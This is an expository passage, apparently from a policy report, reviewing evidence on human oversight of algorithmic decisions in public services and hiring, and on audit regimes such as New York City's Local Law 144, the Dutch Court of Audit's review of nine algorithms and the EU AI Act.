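The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment closest to the AI Act's concerns. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicants did well at a task or repaid more. About a third had no AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals knew which model they had, and those with the generic one had read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

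They followed both models equally. Without AI, they favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals often went against the model's recommendation, however. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Letting the generic model decide alone would therefore probably have led to more discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that but does not show that oversight is useless. It also cannot show whether explanations help, because everyone with an AI saw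 how each characteristic had affected the grade.

In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Few officials get such feedback, because an officer who dismisses a flag rarely learns whether the application was irregular.

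Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. The caseworkers answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, either alone or with suggestions from a simulated chatbot. The researchers controlled how often the suggestions were right.

| Accuracy of the chatbot | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
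|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 76% |

Good advice clearly helped, but the caseworkers could not tell good advice from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04), and they followed its advice about equally often whatever the quality. More experienced caseworkers did hardly any better. With a perfect chatbot, caseworkers still got about a third of the hard questions wrong.

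Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 75% of these correctly. A wrong suggestion cut that share by about two-thirds, while a correct one raised it only to 85%. On these figures, a chatbot must be right more than about 80% of the time to improve answers to easy questions. On hard questions, where unaided caseworkers were right only 22% of the time, even a poor chatbot would help. The estimate for easy questions is rough because only four of them appeared with a wrong suggestion. The result is still worrying for agencies that rely on human review, because a wrong flag on an obviously correct application is the kind of mistake an officer should catch most easily.

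### What counterfactual explanations do for people

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate counterfactual explanations but have seldom tested them with people. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing such methods included any test with users.

In their own experiment, 236 lay participants estimated house prices with an AI's help. One group received no explanation, a second received scores showing how much each feature mattered, a third received an ordinary counterfactual with a single set of changed values, and a fourth received a counterfactual with ranges of values. In the earlier payslip example, the applicant would learn from the ordinary version that seven payslips would have cleared the flag, and from the range version that seven or more would have. The table compares the two counterfactual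 groups with the group that received no explanation.

| What participants did | Single values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated the true price, with the AI's prediction in view | No significant difference | More accurate |
| Guessed what the AI would predict for a new house | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Chose between the AI's estimate and their own | No significant difference | Chose the AI more often |
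| Made the same choice with three of ten facts hidden | No significant difference | No significant difference |

**Understanding.** Ranges helped people judge a price when they also had the AI's prediction, but neither version taught them to predict the AI's output. Röber and colleagues report that earlier studies also had mixed results on whether ordinary counterfactuals improve measured understanding, although people consistently say they find them useful. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) reports gains in two experiments, but its counterfactuals explained the model's confidence. The model's complexity probably matters too. In a test with 1,000 people, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found that people were worse at working out how a changed input would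 affect the result when the calculation had more steps.

**Trust.** The results on trust are also mixed. Some researchers ask people how much they trust a model, while Röber and colleagues counted how often people let the AI decide. Relying on the AI more was sensible in their experiment because it was usually more accurate than the participants, but the same increase in trust would do harm if the model were bad.

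The evidence on the accuracy of decisions is limited. Ranges reduced people's errors in the first task, but Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, so their claim that ranges are clearly superior is too strong. The benefit of single values was close to significant, and a larger experiment might find a significant one.

None of these experiments with counterfactual explanations tested whether people can spot a faulty model. The thesis *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) comes closest. Its explanations, which point out unusual values behind a bad forecast, helped people understand large errors but did not change their trust in the model or their support for using it. Counterfactuals may also be of little help here, because an accurate explanation of one result can look sensible even when the model predicts the wrong target.

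The participants in the house-price experiments were neither officials nor people affected by a model. Officials need to decide whether to follow a flag, and claimants need to find any mistakes in their files. Asking claimants whether they like the letter would be a poor test, because *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people rate the same assessment as less fair when they think an algorithm made it. An agency could instead give volunteers a fictional file with one planted mistake and count how many find it with and without the explanation.

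### Real workloads and the evidence from the field

Most of these experiments gave people easier conditions than caseworkers usually have. The Los Angeles caseworkers had 45 questions and no clients waiting, and they did not have to write their own questions to the chatbot. Even so, 37% failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. Staff who cannot judge a model's quality in a quiet test are unlikely to manage it with a full caseload, but a good test result doesn't tell an agency how they will do on a busy day. Staff may also stop using the tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which evaluates the chatbot project behind the Los Angeles experiment, notes that use tended to decline in a 14-week pilot.

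Some evidence from real offices is much more encouraging. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in American child protection in which an algorithm supported some of the workers' decisions about investigations. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 29% lower than when workers decided without it. The workers also looked more carefully at other information that the algorithm emphasised, and black children came under less surveillance. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score directed more services and foster care to the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell, with no sign of wider racial disparities.

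These trials compare staff who have a score with staff who do not. They show that a score can improve decisions, but not that staff correct it when it is wrong. Two other studies of that question had different results. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child maltreatment hotline where a technical fault had shown workers some wrong scores, and found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness.

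Differences in information probably explain part of the disagreement. In Green and Chen's first experiment, participants had no useful information beyond what was already reflected in the score, so they had little chance of improving on it. Hotline workers, by contrast, can hear the caller and read other records. According to Angelova and colleagues, the successful judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. An agency should therefore ask what information its officers will have that the model does not use. If they will have none, their review will probably add delay and inconsistency.

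The form of the output also affects decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because it made leniency less risky for the judge. A benefits officer may likewise find it safer to investigate a flagged applicant than to explain later why she let a fraudster through. Managers could remove that incentive by not blaming officers for reasonable decisions to dismiss a flag, but better explanations would not.

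### A staff trial before launch

Since the results vary so much with the staff and the task, an agency should test its own officers before relying on their oversight. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the economic research institute ZEW, recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm. Such a trial needs only past cases, so it puts no applicant at risk.

Suppose the benefits agency has 90 officers. It randomly assigns 30 to work without a score, 30 with the score, and 30 with the score and an explanation. Each officer reads 40 old applications and decides which to investigate. The model must not have been trained on these files, and the officers must not have handled them before. The files should come from random checks where possible, and two experienced reviewers should independently confirm the right answer for each. The officers should do the work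 during an ordinary week, with the usual time per file, because testing them on a quiet afternoon in a training room would make the results look better than they would be in normal work.

Every officer's set includes 20 files that the model flagged, 10 of them wrongly, with equal numbers from groups A and B. The other 20 are unflagged, but some are irregular, so the trial can also show whether officers catch what the model missed. This matters only if officers will read unflagged files after launch, because otherwise human review cannot correct any of the model's false negatives.

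The table gives invented results for the flagged files.

| Share of files that officers chose to investigate | No score | Score | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| In order, group A | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| In order, group B | 20% | 55% | 60% |

In this example, the score helps officers find irregular applications, but it also leads them to investigate many more people who did nothing wrong, especially in group B. The explanation makes officers agree with the model more often, whether the model is right or wrong. Among the 1,200 applications that the model flags in a year, adding the explanation would uncover 30 more irregular ones and put 30 more innocent people under investigation. A useful explanation would raise the figure in the first row and lower those in the other two. An agency that measured only how often officers agreed with the model, or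 how satisfied they were, would have judged this explanation a success.

Each figure for group A or B comes from 150 decisions, so a difference of less than about 11 percentage points between the groups could easily be due to chance. The real margin is somewhat wider because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. A small city with 12 officers could have each of them work under all three conditions in random order, with different files each time, or run the trial jointly with other cities. The first option needs fewer officers, but those who have seen the explanations may remember them in later rounds, which would make the conditions harder to compare.

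The agency should decide beforehand what results would stop the launch, for example if officers who see the score wrongly investigate group B noticeably more often than group A. It should also promise not to use the results to rate individual officers, who might otherwise follow the model to be safe.

Old files don't include what an officer learns by phoning an applicant, so the trial may underestimate what human review can achieve. If the results are good enough to go ahead, the agency can start by showing the score for a random half of new applications, much as Northampton County did with its referrals. It can then compare outcomes for applicants in the two halves.

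## How existing audit duties have worked

The AI Act won't require authorities to run staff trials or to let outsiders test most of their models. New York City has had a stricter rule for hiring software since July 2023. Employers may not use certain tools until an independent auditor has tested them for bias and the results are public. Researchers and state auditors found that few of the employers they checked had published an audit, but nobody knows how many of the others were required to.

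### What New York City requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion. An auditor must have tested the software within the past year. The test's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, so the ratio for women is 47% ÷ 48%, or 0.98. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability.

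If a tool only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large disparity when the employer's cut-off is much higher. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 500 from each group score above the median, and the employer interviews the top 200, of whom 150 are men. The published ratio would be 1.00, although women would get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

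The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

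Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men may keep using it once the audit is on the employer's website, though other discrimination law still applies.

Employers also have wide discretion over whether the law covers them. It applies only if they rely solely on the tool's output, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and the interview 45% is not covered, but one that reverses the weights is, even if both use the same software.

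### Few published audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for employers' audits in autumn 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers whether the students had missed anything. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

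A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may consider its tool outside the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. Galdón-Clavell cites the study as showing that 5% of covered employers posted audits, but nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

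Some evidence suggests that the law changed behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City to comply. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work with the law, and several said it had prompted clients to adopt wider checks on their AI. But many of the interviewees sell those checks, and neither study could show whether employers now discriminate less.

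### Why nearly all the published ratios pass

The audits that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8, the American four-fifths threshold. These published audits are probably not typical. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the threshold, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before Wright and colleagues began their search.

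Selective publication can inflate the pass rate the public sees. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 pass and 40 fail. If half of those that pass publish the result but only 5% of those that fail do, the public sees 30 passes and 2 failures, a pass rate of 94% instead of 60%. Employers have a financial reason to withhold failed audits. Breaking Local Law 144 costs at most about $547,500 a year, while a published failure could help someone win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

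In a later and larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference from the earlier study's high pass rate comes from counting audits instead of ratios. The reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios fail and the failures are spread at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one failure. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that 98% of its ratios pass even if half of its audits show a possible problem.

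The ratios themselves are often unreliable because applicants' sex or race is unknown. This was true of some applicants in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the gaps could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, and all of them could belong to the group in question, its true selection rate lies between

selected ÷ (applicants + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

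In the city's example, the tool selects 18 of 41 Native American applicants (44%) and 52% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.85. The sex or race of another 250 applicants is unknown. If all 250 were Native American, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 6% (18 ÷ 291) to 92% (268 ÷ 291), depending on how many of them were selected, and the ratio could be from 0.12 to 1.78. The group also makes up less than 2% of the data, so the auditor may leave out its ratio.

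Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. Under it, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

The rules allow auditors to use test data instead of real applicants' records when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used test data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results provided no information about the tool. Other audits pooled the records of several employers, so readers could not tell whether the employer that posted the audit had contributed any.

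### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints to enforce the city's AI hiring law, but rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

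The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. This comparison is probably the most useful evidence for other regulators, because both reviews covered the same documents. An authority that does not know how to read the audits it receives will miss most of their problems.

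The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that it is interested in algorithmic decisions. Stricter enforcement may follow, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they wrote.

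New York City's own agencies have a lighter duty under Local Law 35, which requires the city to publish a yearly report on the algorithmic tools they use. A state audit found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023). A later audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026). A spokesperson replied that the latest yearly report listed a record number of tools. A longer list could mean that agencies are reporting more honestly or that they use more AI. Nobody can tell which without an outside check, so this duty has much the same weakness as Local Law 144.

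### Nine Dutch government algorithms

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit itself chose nine algorithms then in use, one from each of nine organisations, so the review did not depend on anyone volunteering a result. It looked for a large impact on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use, and included different policy areas and both simple and complex algorithms. The government had no framework of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court tested the nine against one it had developed in 2021 in consultation with many government organisations.

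| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether applicants are medically fit to drive | Met all basic requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Met all basic requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are regular | Met all basic requirements |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
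| Migration directorate | Checks whether foreign nationals are already registered | Outsourced, with no agreement on who is responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Judges passport photographs | Outsourced in the same way, with no assessment of data protection |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Decides on COVID-19 support for businesses | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Awards housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
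| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

Most of these faults have little to do with mathematics. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so an employee could have altered or leaked records unnoticed. New York's bias audits would have caught none of this, because they test only selection rates. The requirements could be met, since the driver testing office met all of them with a system that makes some decisions automatically. But the Court deliberately looked for risky algorithms, so the share of all government algorithms with such faults is probably lower than six in nine.

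The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings and to report to parliament. The Netherlands Court of Audit found the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because they seemed to conflict with what she intended. When the Court counted government AI systems in 2024, more than half had no risk assessment. This suggests that habits changed slowly, although the count did not re-audit these nine systems.

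### What auditors examine and who pays them

Audits outside New York and the Netherlands have similar gaps. Galdón-Clavell reports that Birhane and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 AI audits and found recurring limitations in their scope, their attention to the organisation around the system, and stakeholders' access. Galdón-Clavell also cites a review of 791 measures for evaluating AI. Most of these measures concern the model and its output, so an audit built from them would miss an official who ignores the applicant's explanation.

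Access to data was the main practical problem for the New York auditors. The law puts its duties on employers, but vendors usually hold the data, and some auditors had to pressure vendors to hand it over. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be very easy to pick records that gave "stellar results".

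Requiring auditors to be independent did not ensure that they were, either. Some employers had another department do the audit, although the city's definition of an independent auditor excludes anyone who works for the employer. Other auditors also sold their clients advice on fixing the problems they found, which American law restricts for financial auditors. One auditor said that working closely with clients on their data made a better audit possible. But an auditor who hopes to sell a client more services has a reason not to upset that client. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that graded tools as "passed" even where the sex or race of most applicants was unknown, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

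### Lessons for the EU's self-assessment

| | Who assesses | What the public sees | Effect of a bad result | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | An outside auditor | A summary on the employer's website | None under this law | Up to $1,500 per violation per day |
| Dutch review | The national audit office | A report to parliament | Recommendations to ministers | None |
| AI Act, for most public decisions | The provider | A database entry, but nothing for policing and migration systems | The provider may not declare conformity, and an authority can later order a withdrawal | Fines, but for public bodies only as far as each country allows |

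The AI Act defines its coverage better than the New York law does. Wright and colleagues recommend that a law's coverage depend on a system's purpose instead of how much weight its user gives it, and the AI Act mostly works that way. A provider that claims an exception from the high-risk duties must also register, so a regulator can at least find the claim. But a provider that decides its model is not on the list of high-risk uses need not tell anyone, and its silence will be as hard to interpret as that of the New York employers who posted no audit.

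The New York evidence shows only that independent audits achieve little when the client chooses the auditor, the data and whether anyone sees the result. An EU country that wanted outside review of its benefits models could avoid this problem by letting the audit office or regulator choose the system and the records, as the Dutch Court chose its nine algorithms.

A duty to publish audits works badly when hiding an audit is safer than posting it. Public bodies have less to fear from competitors than companies do, but they fear embarrassment. The EU database will not contain the full test results. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, and found that some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. They want every audit to go to the enforcing agency, which would post them all in one place in a standard format and keep the old ones.

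Neither New York's law nor the Dutch review prevents the use of a model that fails, and under the AI Act, providers judge whether their own models have failed. A city council could add a stronger rule of its own, such as barring a model's launch until someone outside the project confirms that it meets limits the council set in advance.

The size of a fine matters less than the chance of getting caught. A penalty of $1,500 a day would worry most small employers, but not if three-quarters of complaints are misdirected and the regulator finds one problem where there are 17.

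### The cost of checking

Vendors and hiring platforms told New York City that its rules were too broad and demanding. One platform wanted an internal team to replace the independent auditor, and a vendor objected that ten days' notice would burden employers. Some auditors said their clients first asked whether an audit was worth the money. Little public data exists on what these audits cost, so it is hard to judge whether the cost is excessive. The required calculations are simple, and much of the difficulty comes from obtaining the data. Obtaining it should be easier under the AI Act, because the main duties fall on the provider, which already has the model and the test records.

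Documentation takes time too. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers, who often work on several projects at once, tend to regard it as slow and optional. The work would burden a small city that builds one model more than a large vendor that can spread it over many customers.

The shortage of qualified people is the better argument for lighter duties. According to *Worker Protection Metrics*, from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the department's labour office had 13 investigators in 2025 and received 2,494 complaints under all the city's worker protection laws, or about 190 each. It is unclear whether that office also handles hiring tools, but any regulator with that workload will struggle to examine statistical tests closely. In the Netherlands, the Court of Audit would need 49 reviews of up to nine systems each to cover the 433 systems it counted in 2024.

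An audit office could audit the systems that can stop someone's income, plus a few others chosen at random. It could not audit every system, and it does not need to, because the chance of being selected would require every public body to keep its records in order.
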